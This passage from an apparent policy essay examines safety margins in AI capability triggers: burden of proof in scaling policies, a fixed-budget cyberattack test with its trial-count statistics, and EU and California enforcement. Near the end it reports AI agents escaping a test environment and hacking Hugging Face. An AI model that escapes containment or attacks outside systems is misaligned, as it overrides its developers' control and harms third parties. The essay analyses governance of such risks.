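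Under this rule, developers no longer benefit from testing with a small token budget, because such a test can't support the required case. The rule works best for a margin on the trigger. It could also work for a margin on the estimate if the regulator assigned a high default value to any input the developer couldn't support.

But it works only if the judge is hard to convince. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The company generally asked for expert feedback to improve later assessments, though on high-stakes issues it would "likely" ask before deciding. American drug law is stricter. A manufacturer has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the evidence is good enough.

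For automated research, Anthropic has since moved the burden of proof back. Under version 3.4, the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. This keeps some caution, because a forecast of faster progress can be enough. But if the company can't tell whether progress has doubled, the model now stays below the threshold, whereas the old rule required the company to assume the model had crossed it.

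No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a reversed burden of proof also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. Without one, whether a model is passed or held back could depend entirely on how strict the judge is.

### A trigger with a fixed test

Anterola and colleagues propose cyber triggers that would apply to all companies. The lowest trigger uses the simulated 32-step network attack described earlier, with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) and a number of trials chosen in advance. Two models released in April 2026 have completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI treated its model as "High" and introduced safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so no part of its policy took effect. The proposed trigger would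 have required safeguards from both companies.

Fixing the token budget prevents a developer from getting a lower score by using fewer tokens. On this attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens has improved performance by up to 59%. Fixing the number of trials prevents a developer from choosing when to stop testing.

The statistical part of the proposal doesn't do what Anterola and colleagues intend. They use a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end of a 95% interval, the model would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the model would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. For two successes in ten, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The trigger goes off when the lower end is above zero, which is meant to keep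 the verdict from depending on "a single noisy draw".

A single success always puts the lower end of the interval above zero, at about 0.25% for one success in ten and about 0.025% for one in a hundred. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule is therefore the same as requiring safeguards after any success.

Requiring safeguards after one success is reasonable because, barring a scoring mistake, one success shows that the model can complete the attack. The random error that matters is a capable model failing every trial by chance. Fewer trials make this more likely, so under this rule they always help the developer. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials, and a 77% chance of failing all five if the developer persuades the regulator to accept only five.

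A rule based on the upper end of the interval reverses that. It would require safeguards unless the upper end was below some limit, such as 5%.

| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 77% |
| 10 | 31% | 60% |
| 36 | 9.7% | 16% |
| 72 | 5.0% (just under) | 2.5% |

After n failures and no successes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). That is 31% after ten failures, and it takes 72 to get below 5%. Anterola and colleagues list three models that failed every attempt as having a success rate below 5%, but 10 or 15 attempts per model are too few to show that. If the regulator's limit were 5%, these results would not have exempted any of the three from safeguards.

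Running 72 trials need not cost much. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens each cost less than $60, so at similar prices 72 attempts with twice the token budget would cost less than $9,000. Running that many trials is harder in a study of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen, because each trial takes a person weeks. For such studies, a regulator would have to accept a higher limit or rely on tests of single steps.

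The strict rule also produces more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, would complete the attack at least once in 72 trials about half the time, and would then need safeguards. If only full completions counted, even GPT-4o from 2024 would need safeguards after ten failures, although with a smaller budget it completed fewer than two of the 32 steps on average. A sensible rule would clear a model that gets stuck so early without requiring 72 trials. The regulator also has to fix the number of trials beforehand. Otherwise, a developer whose model succeeded once could keep testing until the upper end fell below 5%, which would take 110 trials in total if all the others failed.

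A fixed test goes out of date. Anthropic dropped its original rule of using 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, along with the sixfold buffer, partly because new research can overtake specific methods. Attackers will be able to afford more than 100 million tokens as prices fall, and a test left unchanged for years may end up in training data. The regulator could address this by revising the test on a published schedule and keeping a private version. It should make the revisions itself, since a developer that can change the test can also change the trigger.

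### What the law can check

Anterola and colleagues describe the proposed cyber trigger as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because no public body can require companies to meet a shared minimum. Existing law gives regulators more power over what developers disclose about their margins than over the size of those margins.

Companies already have to describe their safety margins to the AI Office under Measure 7.2 of the EU code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The AI Office could therefore ask a company for its estimate without the margin, the factor it chose and any estimates it discarded.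 A company that lied would risk a fine, but this wouldn't correct low estimates that a company's analysts sincerely believe.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. As of mid-October, it had not found a breach of the rules or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

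Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, because it mostly exempts testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The dispute matters more for a trigger meant to act during training, or for a model that the company uses only internally, than for a margin that a company has to report before release.

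California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It sets no common minimum margin, and a promise of a tenfold margin is much easier to break than a promise of an "appropriate" one, so the law gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so its own policy may not be the binding document. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect much motivated reasoning.

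California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's testing relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The suit alleges public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

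The case concerns security during testing, and no enforcement action over the size of a margin was publicly known as of early December 2026. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a developer that publishes a risk estimate it knows is too low could face a similar claim, even in a state with no law on margins.
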